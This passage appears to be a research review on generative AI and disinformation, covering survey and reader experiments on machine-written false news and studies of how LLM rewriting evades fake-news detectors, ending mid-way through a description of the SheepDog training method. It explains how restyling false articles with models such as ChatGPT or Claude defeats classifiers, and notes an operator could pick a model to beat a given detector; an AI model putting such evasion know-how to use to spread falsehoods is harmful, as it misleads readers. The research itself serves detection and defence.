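Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people already have access to far more falsehood than they consume. Most people consume little because they prefer familiar news sources, while a small group of heavy consumers distrust those sources and seek out alternatives, which they easily find. Producing more falsehood would therefore not change what either group reads. Better quality would also add little, since a real photograph with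 a false caption can already mislead people. Personalized messages still have to reach the right person, and writing them does not solve that problem. Simon and Altay argued similarly in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after the 2024 elections.

Much of the evidence since then fits their argument. The six X accounts gained their followers before any chatbot arrived, and the campaign against Takaichi had hundreds of staff but hardly any viewers. Full Fact still sees genuine information used misleadingly more often than fabricated information. DC Weekly published more after its switch but was no more persuasive, so any gain in influence had to come from reaching more readers.

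Lucas and colleagues make the opposing case in *The longtail impact of generative AI on disinformation* (2024). Macko and colleagues summarize it as the view that specific "longtail" contexts face risks that the general argument overlooks. Even if the general argument is true of the average consumer of English-language news, speakers of a small language, or residents of a town with one struggling newspaper, may have little reliable reporting and few plausible fakes. Foreign operations once struggled to write fluent articles in languages that few of their staff spoke. A model largely removes that obstacle, and a few dozen articles could then make up a noticeable part of what those people read.

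The high flagged shares for Polish are only weak evidence here because the false alarm rates are so uncertain. Polish and French are also not small languages.

The stronger evidence concerns fake writers. The operation behind "Manuel Godsin" could not build an audience on Facebook, so it offered finished articles to websites that already had one. Newsrooms short of money have an incentive to accept free articles, and a model makes it easy to supply both the articles and a plausible author. Easily produced text can therefore help an operation get distribution, which Simon, Altay and Mercier treat as a separate and harder problem than producing the text. The Iranian operation's almost 100 articles suggest that the method can be repeated.

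Commercial publishers have also bought legitimate news publications to reach their readers. *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* (2026), from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), recounts an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company run by three Australian brothers. The company bought dozens of these publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. Many of the authors had invented credentials, and some stories contained contradictions typical of unedited AI text. The company later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". These articles are not all disinformation, since a story with a false byline can still be accurate, but readers had no warning that their source had changed.

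The best-known harmful case in Britain also involved a site run for money. After the murder of three children in Southport in 2024, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect, which spread widely in the days when riots broke out. Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, reports on an Alan Turing Institute study that found the site existed to generate income and counted over 2,000 AI-made sites that look like news. According to The Independent's *Investigation urged into AI tools driving fake news to generate income* (2026), AI tools repackaged articles to make them look credible. The case supports both sides of the argument. Demand was intense because people wanted a name that the police had not released, and one false name was enough to meet it. But automation helps to explain why a site with so little editorial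 oversight existed to publish it.

The disagreement is therefore about how often easily produced text reaches an audience that someone else has built. The Breakout Scale records where a story appeared, not how many people read it there or believed it. Readership figures for the planted articles would be far more informative than further counts of the articles.

Experts in the field are worried about AI disinformation, though less about text than about other media, except on health. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 researchers and practitioners between July 2025 and March 2026 for *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On a scale from 1 (not threatening) to 7 (extremely threatening), respondents gave video an average of 6.19, audio 5.91, images 5.74 and text 5.57. On health, text scored highest, at 5.80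 against 5.13 for video, possibly because health falsehoods mostly reach people in writing. Respondents rated government regulation the most effective of five countermeasures, at 5.24 out of 7, and technical detection the least effective, at 4.57.

Most of these differences are too small to be reliable with 54 respondents, as the researchers say. Only 11.9% of the people they contacted took part, and those who did may be more worried than the rest. The sample is also a poor test of the longtail argument, because 91% of the respondents work in Europe or North America and none work in Africa or Latin America, where the "Manuel Godsin" and research center operations were active. The survey also measures opinion rather than impact. Loth and colleagues note that the low rating for text is broadly consistent with earlier work in which untrained people found fabricated video and audio harder to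 identify as synthetic than fabricated text.

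## Are false stories harder for readers to recognise when a language model wrote them?

Chen and Shu measured how readily ChatGPT complied with requests for misinformation and tested whether ordinary people recognized the results as false.

### The same false stories in human and machine wording

Their dataset, LLMFake, starts from false stories by human writers: 270 political ones from the PolitiFact collection, 231 celebrity ones from GossipCop and 86 about COVID-19 from CoAID. ChatGPT and six open models each wrote three new versions of every story. A paraphrase kept the content and changed the wording. A rewrite also kept the content, but the model had to make it more convincing in a calm, serious style. For an expansion, the model received only the opening sentences and wrote a news item around them. This gave 12,327 machine-written versions of 587 stories.

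The dataset also includes ChatGPT's answers to open requests for misinformation and to requests to falsify a true story. In other cases, the request was only for a piece of news, and the answer was false because ChatGPT made up names, dates, figures and quotations.

For the human test, Chen and Shu recruited ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and required no experience. Each worker read 650 items in random order and marked each "factual" or "nonfactual" from the text alone. The human-written items came from PolitiFact and the machine-written ones from ChatGPT.

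| How the item was made | Items | Spotted as false, average | Lowest and highest worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 100 | 40.7% | 29%, 56% |
| Paraphrase of a false story | 50 | 38.4% | 30%, 54% |
| True story that ChatGPT falsified | 100 | 34.3% | 22%, 49% |
| Open request for misinformation, subject named | 100 | 33.2% | 20%, 51% |
| Rewrite of a false story | 50 | 24.2% | 12%, 38% |
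| Open request for misinformation, no subject | 100 | 21.8% | 13%, 44% |
| Expansion of a false story's opening | 50 | 21.4% | 10%, 36% |
| Plain request for news, details invented | 100 | 9.6% | 2%, 19% |

Paraphrasing made little difference, and four of the ten workers spotted more paraphrases than originals. Nine were worse at spotting rewrites than originals, and all ten were worse at spotting expansions. Paired t-tests comparing each worker's two scores gave p-values below 0.0001 for both rewrites and expansions.

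Those p-values show that the ten workers agreed with one another, but they don't account for which stories were chosen. Chen and Shu drew the 50 rewrites at random from the pool instead of pairing each with its original. If the draw included milder stories, every worker's score would have dropped. Expansion also changes more than style, because the model never sees the rest of the original, including any wilder claims that might have put readers off.

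The 9.6% figure is the most striking, but it is the least informative about deceptive writing. The workers had to judge without looking anything up, and a routine-sounding report with an invented date or quotation gives a reader no reason to doubt it.

### More believable, or harder to tell from the truth?

On average, the workers spotted fewer than half of the false stories in every category, which is worse than flipping a coin. Only one worker spotted more than half of the human-written ones. The workers mostly believed the stories, whether a person or a language model had written them.

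Because every story was false, the experiment measured how often readers failed to recognise false stories (59.3% for human-written stories and 75.8% for rewrites) but not how often they mistook true stories for false ones. The higher rate for rewrites could mean that rewriting made false stories harder to tell from true ones, or that it makes any story, true or false, more believable.

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates the two. It measures how well someone distinguishes false items from true ones as

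sensitivity = z(share of false items spotted) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose the workers would have wrongly rejected 15% of true stories in human wording. Their sensitivity would be −0.24 − (−1.04), or 0.80. If they also rejected 15% of true stories after ChatGPT had rewritten them, it would fall to 0.34. But if rewriting made true stories more credible too, so that the workers rejected only 6.7% of them, it would stay at 0.80. They would believe more falsehoods without being any worse at telling them from the truth, and honest writers who use chatbots would gain as much credibility as liars. Chen and Shu's results fit both cases.

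### Experiments that include true stories

Tests that include true items suggest a much smaller effect. Williams and colleagues report that Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people in five countries true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3. Participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognizing false tweets by people and 0.89 at recognizing those by GPT-3, a small but statistically significant gap (p = 0.0032). Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, add that participants in the same experiment judged true tweets more quickly and accurately when GPT-3 had written them. People apparently found GPT-3's tweets slightly more believable, whether true or false.

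The largest experiment found the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-4o. Stefkovics and Gere (2026, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*) surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each respondent rated how real eight short news items about the Russo-Ukrainian war seemed, on a four-point scale. Four items were human-written, two true and two false, and the other four were true and false items by GPT-4o. To make each GPT-4o item, the researchers gave the model a human-written headline and had it produce a similar headline, a short text and an image. No respondent saw both the human and GPT-4o versions of a story.

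Respondents rated 57% of true items and 34% of false ones as mostly or completely real. Overall, falsity lowered belief by about 0.5 standard deviations, while GPT-4o's authorship raised it by 0.08. The effect of GPT-4o's authorship on willingness to share was smaller still, at 0.02. In countries that don't border Russia or Ukraine, the average rating of true items was 2.57 for human-written versions and 2.64 for GPT-4o's. For false items it was 2.14 and 2.19. GPT-4o's versions were slightly more believable whether or not they were true, but the gap between true and false items was about the same (0.43 for human writing, 0.45 for GPT-4o's).

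The survey was better designed to detect small differences than Chen and Shu's test, but three of its features could have hidden an effect of machine style. Local experts translated the items from English into each country's language, so most respondents read a human translator's wording. The human-written items came with photographs and the GPT-4o items came with synthetic images, so the ratings reflect the pictures as well as the text. All the items concerned one war, about which many Europeans already had opinions.

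Not every experiment finds AI-written falsehoods more believable than human-written ones. Stefkovics and Gere cite an experiment by Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) in which Americans rated AI-written falsehoods about COVID-19 as less accurate, though they were about equally willing to share either kind.

The drop of 16.5 percentage points that Chen and Shu found for rewrites is therefore unusually large. Their instruction to be convincing may account for some of it, since plain paraphrasing produced a drop of only 2.3 points. It can't explain the drop for expansions, which ChatGPT wrote without that instruction and by much the same method as GPT-4o's items in the European survey. Perhaps the expansions were harder to recognise because ChatGPT turned an opening into a complete, orderly news item, while both versions in the survey had the same short format.

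How often false stories fool readers also varies a lot between experiments. Europeans doubted about two thirds of the false items, while Chen and Shu's workers doubted 41% of the human-written ones. But the Europeans also doubted 43% of the true items. A 2025 review by Pfänder and Altay, cited by Stefkovics and Gere, found that people are generally more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora’s Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2025), 110 people used language models to create 252 fake stories, and 84 others recognized about 60% of them. Although the writers could add their own ideas to the model's, readers caught a far larger share of their stories than Chen and Shu's workers caught of ChatGPT's rewrites.

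Machine-written text may still be gaining credibility. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based scientific consortium, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, more recent studies report higher perceived accuracy and credibility for AI-generated text, while people have grown more skeptical of visual fakes. Better models could explain this trend, but so could changes in the topics or methods researchers chose. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that the panel concluded text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI. By contrast, the 54 specialists in the *Misinformation Review* survey had rated text the least threatening of four media.

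### Asking about truth and authorship separately

Many earlier experiments asked readers only whether a text was real or fake. "Fake" can mean that the claims are false or that a machine wrote the text. If a reporter writes an accurate article about a water company and a chatbot polishes the prose, a reader who calls it fake is wrong about the facts but may have noticed something about the writing. Researchers can't tell from that answer which meaning the reader had in mind.

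In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to judge separately whether a news fragment was machine-written and whether it was fake. Participants on their website, JudgeGPT, rated each fragment with two sliders, one running from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". A third slider recorded how familiar they were with the topic. The machine-written fragments, some true and some false, came from six models, ranging from GPT-4o to small open ones such as Mistral 7B. The team collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, most of them European and university-educated.

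The average authorship ratings of human-written and machine-written fragments differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Every model's average lay between 0.44 and 0.55, close to the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale. The legitimacy ratings also overlapped almost completely, so participants found machine-written news about as credible as human-written news. The paper doesn't report how often they correctly told true stories from false ones.

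That null result is weaker than the number of judgments suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human-written fragments, too few to rule out a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people judging at least five fragments each, as the paper states, would have made at least 5,270 judgments, more than it reports.

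*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), an earlier analysis of 918 ratings by 154 people on the same website, reported that GPT-4's texts looked far more human than any other model's. On a scale where 0 meant definitely human, GPT-4 averaged 0.20 and the next-lowest model 0.44. In the larger sample, GPT-4 was no different from the others, so the gap was probably due to too few ratings.

### Suspicion and fatigue

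The third JudgeGPT paper, Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), does report accuracy. Across 2,438 judgments, its 504 participants identified 58.4% of machine-written texts as machine-written and 68.1% of fake content as fake. The paper cites the same data archive as *Can Humans Tell?*, so it is not independent evidence.

People who said they were more familiar with fake news were more likely to suspect that a machine had written a story (r = 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but they were hardly more accurate (correlations below 0.12). In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.35 between familiarity and accuracy about authorship, and suggested teaching people to analyze news. The weaker correlations undercut that finding. If familiarity mostly makes readers more suspicious, awareness campaigns could lead them to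 doubt more true stories without catching many more false ones.

Participants were also worse at identifying machine authorship when the content was true, recognizing only 44.6% of legitimate machine-written texts compared with 58.6% of fake ones. They may have treated implausible claims as a sign of machine authorship, the confusion that the separate sliders were meant to remove.

Participants who took longer than the median of 34 seconds were also more accurate, judging truth correctly 74.1% of the time, against 67.3% for faster participants. This may be because careful readers take longer, so it doesn't show that slowing people down would help.

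The most widely repeated JudgeGPT finding concerns fatigue. Accuracy at spotting fakes fell from 71.2% over a person's first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30, while accuracy at judging authorship stayed near 56%. Loth and colleagues suggest that disinformation campaigns could exploit this by flooding readers with text, which language models make easy to produce, but they call the result exploratory and did not test such a campaign.

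This comparison calls for caution because the earlier figure covers everyone, while the later one comes from a small, persistent group. The average participant gave fewer than five judgments, and at most 96 of the 504 can have reached a 21st item. *Can Humans Tell?* also reports a different pattern, with accuracy rising over the first 15 to 20 items and falling only after about 30. By then, tired participants were increasingly answering "fake", which should have made them catch more fakes, not fewer.

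### Does a machine byline reduce belief?

Participants in most of these experiments did not know who had written each text. Spearing and colleagues tested whether readers are less persuaded by a misleading article when they are told that AI wrote it. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone, and then edited it. Some of the 603 Americans in the first experiment saw the article credited to "Alex Kennedy" and others saw it credited to ChatGPT, while a control group read an unrelated article about a radio host. Readers of the misleading article agreed more with its claims than the control group did, and the byline made no significant difference.

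In Spearing and colleagues' study, warning people beforehand that chatbots can be biased and invent facts lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In the second experiment, a correction after reading reduced that influence, but only the warning and correction together removed it. The IPIE's review found corrections before exposure to be the most consistently effective countermeasure, but those corrections address the false claim itself, while the warning in this study addressed only the trustworthiness of its source.

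## Do detectors trained on human-written falsehoods still catch machine-written ones?

A trained classifier relies only on patterns in the labeled articles it learned from, and before ChatGPT, people wrote nearly all of those articles. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues tested whether such a classifier still works on disinformation written by an LLM. In the worst case it missed 77.9% of the fakes, but it caught almost 99% of another machine-written set.

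### Three sets of ChatGPT fakes

Jiang and colleagues started from their human-written benchmark and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) produce three new sets of false articles.

For the polished set, ChatGPT rewrote the benchmark's false articles in a formal tone but kept their content. The new versions had 74% fewer swear words, 75% less conversational language and 11% fewer emotional words. For the mixed set, it merged a false article with a true one. For the invented set, it took a true article, kept the people, places and dates, and reworked the events around the 2028 US presidential election. It wrote three versions of each story, in the styles of CNN, Fox News and Reuters.

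| Set | Starting material | Articles | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | – | 23,525 | 0.07% |
| Polished | False articles | 23,278 | 1.20% |
| Mixed | False and true articles | 1,000 | 15.40% |
| Invented | True articles | 1,737 | 77.93% |

The classifier was a version of RoBERTa trained on human-written news. It had little trouble with the polished set, so removing slang and swearing from a false article did not get it past the classifier.

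All four sets contain only false articles, so the experiment can't measure the false alarm rate or show how the classifier would treat a true article that ChatGPT had polished.

### What the 77.9% counts

The paper reports 445 misses in the invented set, which is 77.93% of 571 articles but only 26% of 1,737. The classifier missed 300 of the CNN versions (52.5%), 290 of the Fox News versions (50.8%) and 379 of the Reuters versions (66.4%), and these percentages also imply a total of 571 for each style.

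The most likely explanation is that 571 is a number of stories, each in three versions, and that the headline figure of 77.9% counts a story as missed if any version passed. Jiang and colleagues do not state this rule, and the counts would also fit a rule that required two of the three versions to pass. They also do not explain why the base is 571 when 1,737 articles in three versions make 579 stories. On either reading, the classifier missed 969 of 1,713 articles, or 56.6%, and this is the figure to compare with the other sets. If any one version was enough, the 77.9% is the share of stories that got through at least once, which matters to an operator who can publish three versions and needs only one to pass.

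A miss rate of 56.6% is still worse than a coin flip. However, the sets differ in more than difficulty, because all the true news in this benchmark comes from Reuters. The polished set contains no Reuters material, the mixed set contains some, and the invented set consists of reworked Reuters reports. The miss rates rise in the same order. A classifier that had only learned to recognize Reuters reports would produce this pattern even if people had written all the fakes.

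The set is also unusual because it concerns the 2028 election. Any reader in 2023 would have known that a report on that election's events was false, or at least not news, but the classifier could not use the date because it only compares wording.

### Why the Reuters versions passed most often

Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences between outlets to political bias. They think the classifier tends to accept news written in a centrist style and reject news written in a liberal or conservative one, probably because of its training data. If the classifier was trained on their benchmark, a simpler explanation is that it learned to treat Reuters' style as a sign of truth.

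The paper is inconsistent about the training data. Its introduction describes a RoBERTa model trained on the human-written benchmark, but a later section says the articles came from "diverse online news outlets". The paper credits the method to Iceland's *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023), but those classifiers saw only titles, whereas this one read up to 500 words of each article. A closer match is *Fake News Recognition*, a public RoBERTa classifier on Hugging Face. Its page lists the same 500-word limit and says it was trained on more than 40,000 articles from different media, close to the benchmark's 44,942. This may well be the classifier the paper used, though neither source confirms it.

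If the classifier was trained on the benchmark, the Reuters explanation is probably right. The 0.07% miss rate would then come from articles in the classifier's training data, because the test covered every false article in the collection. If the classifier was trained on other outlets, the Reuters explanation is only a guess.

### False news as CNN, true news as a tabloid

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) changed only the style of the articles, whereas Jiang and colleagues had changed the claims as well. They used three collections of human-written articles, half of them false: 450 political articles from PolitiFact, 7,916 celebrity stories from GossipCop and 7,500 articles from Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), whose false half consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They trained detectors on the original articles, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the test articles, putting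 the false ones in the style of CNN and the true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid.

The table shows F1 scores for four of the thirteen detectors before and after the rewriting. Each score averages the F1 for false articles and the F1 for true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a balanced test, random guessing scores about 50, and giving every article the same answer scores 33.

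| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| BERT (trained) | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (zero-shot judge) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B (zero-shot judge) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

RoBERTa lost 11 points on PolitiFact and 30 on LUN, where its performance fell close to chance. In one example, it correctly flagged an article claiming that cannabis oil cures cancer but failed to flag two restyled versions of it.

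The largest drop was 38 points, for Llama 2 on LUN. Llama 2 had no labeled examples, so it must have learned during pretraining to associate sober prose with truth. Its score of 32.6 is no better than it would get by giving every article the same label.

These falls overstate what a disinformation campaign would gain from restyling, because the test also rewrote true news in a tabloid style, and someone spreading falsehoods controls only the false articles. Wu and colleagues also tried having the false articles imitate The New York Times instead of CNN, and the true ones imitate The Sun, a British tabloid, instead of the National Enquirer. On LUN, RoBERTa's score after rewriting was 52.5 with CNN and the National Enquirer, 53.6 when The New York Times replaced CNN, and 68.3 when The Sun replaced the National Enquirer. Changing the tabloid raised the score by 16 points although the false articles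 were identical, so a good part of the 30-point fall must be false alarms on true news. On the other two collections, the choice of outlets made little difference.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the much worse results on LUN. Satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, so a classifier trained on them can rely heavily on style and do worse when the style changes. They also say that LUN's training and test articles come from different publishers, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of a random split, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

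### How style comes to stand in for truth

A shortcut is a pattern that correlates with the true or false label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a claim true.

The shortcuts are easy to see in some of the simpler models in Iceland's study. One type, AdaBoost, combines 50 tests, each based on a single word. On a collection of about 20,000 news titles, the first test used the word "york" and sorted 80% of the training titles correctly, presumably because many reliable titles included the name of The New York Times. On the titles from the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used, the first test used "video" and sorted 66% correctly. Neither word indicates whether a story is true, and both tests would stop working if the titles came from somewhere else.

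Larger models fit their training data better but can fail just as badly on other data. Iceland's RoBERTa detector reached 99.9% accuracy on titles from that benchmark, but it caught only 50% of the new titles that Grover, a 2019 news generator, wrote for the false articles.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, created shortcuts to test how strongly classifiers rely on them. Across 16 collections, a small LLM, Llama 3 8B, rewrote true and false articles with a chosen feature, such as a formal or informal tone. In the training data, one tone went with truth and the other with falsehood, and the test data reversed the pairing. BERT's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 8.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been following the tone in nearly every case. Another classifier, DeBERTa, learned from articles whose sentiment indicated whether they were true or false.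 It became up to 27% better at telling positive from negative text, though it had no training for that task.

This is a worst case, because no real collection has such a perfect link that then reverses completely. Wan and colleagues also trained only a small network on top of BERT and left BERT's own weights unchanged, so a fully trained model might behave somewhat differently. But they found milder versions of the problem in existing collections when they split the original articles so that a feature already present went with different labels in training and in testing. When that feature was how predictable the wording was, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 79% to 26% on GossipCop and from 97% to 77% on PolitiFact. With other features and collections, accuracy barely changed or even rose. How much accuracy a detector loses therefore depends a lot on what its training articles happen to have in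 common.

Wan and colleagues used two LLMs, Mistral and Llama 3, as zero-shot judges, and conclude that such judges are robust because their performance hardly changed when the tone was reversed. The test could not really show this. A zero-shot judge learns nothing from the training articles, so reversing a pattern found in them cannot mislead it. The judges' accuracies were also only 54% and 59% before any change, which left little room to fall. The results with CNN and the National Enquirer are better evidence because the disguise used associations that LLMs already have, and the judges did badly there.

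### True stories that detectors flag as false

In the same year as the study by Jiang and colleagues, Su and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite problem. They trained ten detectors on true and false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT, most of them about celebrities. The largest RoBERTa model caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's false articles but only 78% of those written by people.

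They then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 76% of the paraphrases as fake, compared with 19% of true articles in their original wording. The other nine detectors wrongly flagged between 42% and 69% of the paraphrases. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs from each of their two collections and rated the versions about equally readable and authentic, so paraphrasing had not obviously made the articles less accurate. In the invented town, the reporter who had a chatbot polish an accurate article about water charges could easily see it flagged as fake.

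The detectors' training data contained machine-written false articles but no machine-written true ones. Every training article in ChatGPT's style was therefore false, and the detectors learned to treat that style as a sign of falsehood. When Su and colleagues added machine-paraphrased true articles to the training data, RoBERTa correctly classified 91% of such articles as true in the test. It also caught 84% of the human-written fakes, up from 78%.

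### The mix of articles in the training data

If detectors use machine authorship as a shortcut, whether they lean towards calling machine-written news true or false should depend on how much of the true and false training news was machine-written. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, tested this with the same collection of celebrity stories. They varied how much of the true and false training news came from ChatGPT, then tested each detector on true and false stories written by humans and by machines. The table gives results for the largest RoBERTa model.

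| True articles in training | False articles in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All human-written | All human-written | Almost as accurate on ChatGPT's articles as on human-written ones |
| All human-written | One third by ChatGPT | Catches 99% of ChatGPT's fakes, but flags far more of its true articles |
| Half by ChatGPT | All human-written | Catches 80% of human-written fakes and 20% of ChatGPT's |
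| Half by ChatGPT | All by ChatGPT | Catches 26% of human-written fakes |
| All by ChatGPT | All human-written | Catches 4% of ChatGPT's fakes |
| All by ChatGPT | One third by ChatGPT | Catches 98% of ChatGPT's fakes |

The same network can miss 96% of ChatGPT's fakes or catch nearly all of them, depending on its training data. If only the false training articles include machine-written text, the detector treats machine style as a sign of falsehood, as in the earlier study. If only the true articles include it, the detector treats machine style as a sign of truth and misses machine-written falsehoods. When both classes include some, authorship is a less useful clue and the detector has to rely on others.

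The first row largely agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues when the same kinds of story are compared. Their detectors trained only on human-written articles did much worse on GPT-3.5's rewrites in the experiment with CNN and the National Enquirer, but on GossipCop, the source of the celebrity stories here, RoBERTa lost only three points to restyling. The fakes also differ, because Su, Cardie and Nakov had ChatGPT write a new false article from the title and description of an existing one, without asking it to sound like a serious newspaper. A published example from their collection, about a celebrity couple's panic room, begins "In a shocking move". Such an article would still contain plenty of the gossip-magazine prose that a classifier had learned to treat as a sign of falsehood.

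They recommend training on human-written articles alone when nobody knows how much of the news a detector will face is machine-written. Their own tests on political news from PolitiFact show a limit to that advice. RoBERTa, trained only on human-written celebrity stories, became 7 points less accurate on ChatGPT's false articles when the subject changed, and 52 points less accurate on true articles by people. The change of subject reduced accuracy far more than the change of author did. Adding true and false machine-written articles to the training data reduced these losses for most models, though RoBERTa still lost 44 points on the human-written true articles. They therefore suggest some mixing for detectors that have to work across subjects.

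The most worrying rows of the table apply to people who build new training collections. Macko and colleagues estimate that only a few percent of the falsehoods in fact-checking archives are machine-written, while honest writers increasingly use chatbots to polish their work. A collection that combined recent true news with older falsehoods could therefore teach a classifier that machine-written text is true. The classifier would look accurate on a test set drawn from the same collection but would miss a large share of machine-written falsehoods.

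### Tests with newer language models

Researchers have since published many methods of rewriting a false claim so that it keeps its meaning but loses the surface features that detectors rely on. Wei and colleagues treat these methods as a separate category of attack. Most of the experiments above used ChatGPT or models of its generation. *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering* (Mehdiyev, 2026) repeated the basic test with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three have newer successors, but they write much better than the models of 2023.

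Mehdiyev took 1,000 false articles from the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used and had each of the three models rewrite every article once, changing the style but keeping the claim. Three LLM judges checked the rewrites, and all three models had preserved the claim in 906 of the articles. The four detectors were trained only on human-written articles from the benchmark. Two were simple models that count how often words occur, and two were neural networks. The table gives their F1 scores for false articles.

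| Detector | Original fakes | After GPT-4o | After Claude | After Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Word counts, support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

An F1 score of 0.738 can sound tolerable, but the true articles were the same 906 in every column, so it is possible to work out roughly how many fakes got through. If C is the number of false articles caught and A the number of false alarms,

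F1 = 2C / (C + A + 906), so C = F1 × (906 + A) / (2 − F1)

DeBERTa's scores imply that it caught between 530 and 546 of Claude's rewrites and missed about 40%. By the same calculation, RoBERTa missed roughly a quarter of Gemini's rewrites. Both networks had missed no more than 3% of the original fakes.

Those miss rates are far higher than the 1.2% that Jiang and colleagues found for ChatGPT's polished versions of articles from the same collection. One possible reason is better rewriting. Another is that Mehdiyev removed the opening line that identifies the true articles as Reuters reports. A classifier trained on articles with those lines can flag almost anything that lacks one, including polished fakes. It would do very well on polished fakes in a test but be almost useless on true news from any other publisher.

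The language model whose rewrites did the most harm differed from detector to detector, and larger changes to the articles did not reliably do more harm. Mehdiyev measured 20 features of style, such as sentence length, pronouns and sentiment. Claude changed these features the most and Gemini the least, yet Gemini's rewrites did the most harm to RoBERTa and to one of the word-count detectors. This fits the idea that detectors rely on shortcuts, so a rewrite hurts a detector if it changes the particular features that detector uses, even if the overall change is small. A disinformation operator who knew which detector a platform used could choose a language model accordingly, and a platform that tested its detector against only one language model could badly underestimate the detector's weaknesses.

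Mehdiyev also concludes that larger detectors are more fragile, because DeBERTa's performance fell the most and a word-count model's fell the least. Four detectors are too few to show this, and by the paper's own figures DeBERTa is smaller than RoBERTa (304 million parameters against 355 million). Simple models aren't dependable either. In Iceland's tests, a word-count method called naive Bayes caught 83% of Grover's false titles in one collection and 14% in another.

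The benchmark's articles date from 2016 and 2017, and Mehdiyev acknowledges that some of the loss may reflect changes in writing since then rather than anything specific to LLMs. It is also unclear from the paper how many of the 906 original fakes the detectors had already seen in training. Any overlap would inflate the scores in the first column.

False stories built around accurate material are also still difficult for LLMs used as judges. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested such judges on machine-written fake news produced with several strategies. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were noticeably more accurate than older models, and allowing them more reasoning helped further. Overall, accuracy was lower on stories that combined facts with partial falsehoods, such as a small misrepresentation or an invented context. The mixed and invented sets of 2023 were built the same way. An accurate report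 with one altered figure reads almost exactly like the original, so even a detector that ignored style would need to know the correct figure.

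## Can trained detectors be made robust to rewriting?

Rewriting causes trained classifiers to make errors largely because style correlated with whether an article was true in their training data. Su, Cardie and Nakov weakened that correlation by adding machine-written articles to both the true and false classes. Other researchers have since gone further, using an LLM to rewrite every training article in several styles, or in a single neutral one, so that style barely predicts the label.

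### One story in three styles

Wu and colleagues, who had disguised false stories as CNN reports, also built SheepDog, a detector meant to withstand such disguises. Before training, GPT-3.5 rewrites each article, true or false, in two tones. One is typical of reliable news (randomly either "objective and professional" or "neutral") and the other is typical of unreliable news (randomly either "emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). The training data therefore includes true and false articles in both tones. A RoBERTa network reads the original and both rewrites and gives each a probability of being false.

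Call these probabilities p for the original, r for the reliable-sounding version and u for the unreliable-sounding one. Training minimizes the sum of three losses. The news loss is the ordinary classifier loss, known as cross-entropy, and it applies only to the original. The style loss pulls the verdicts on the two rewrites towards the verdict on the original:

style loss = ½ [KL(p, r) + KL(p, u)]

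KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

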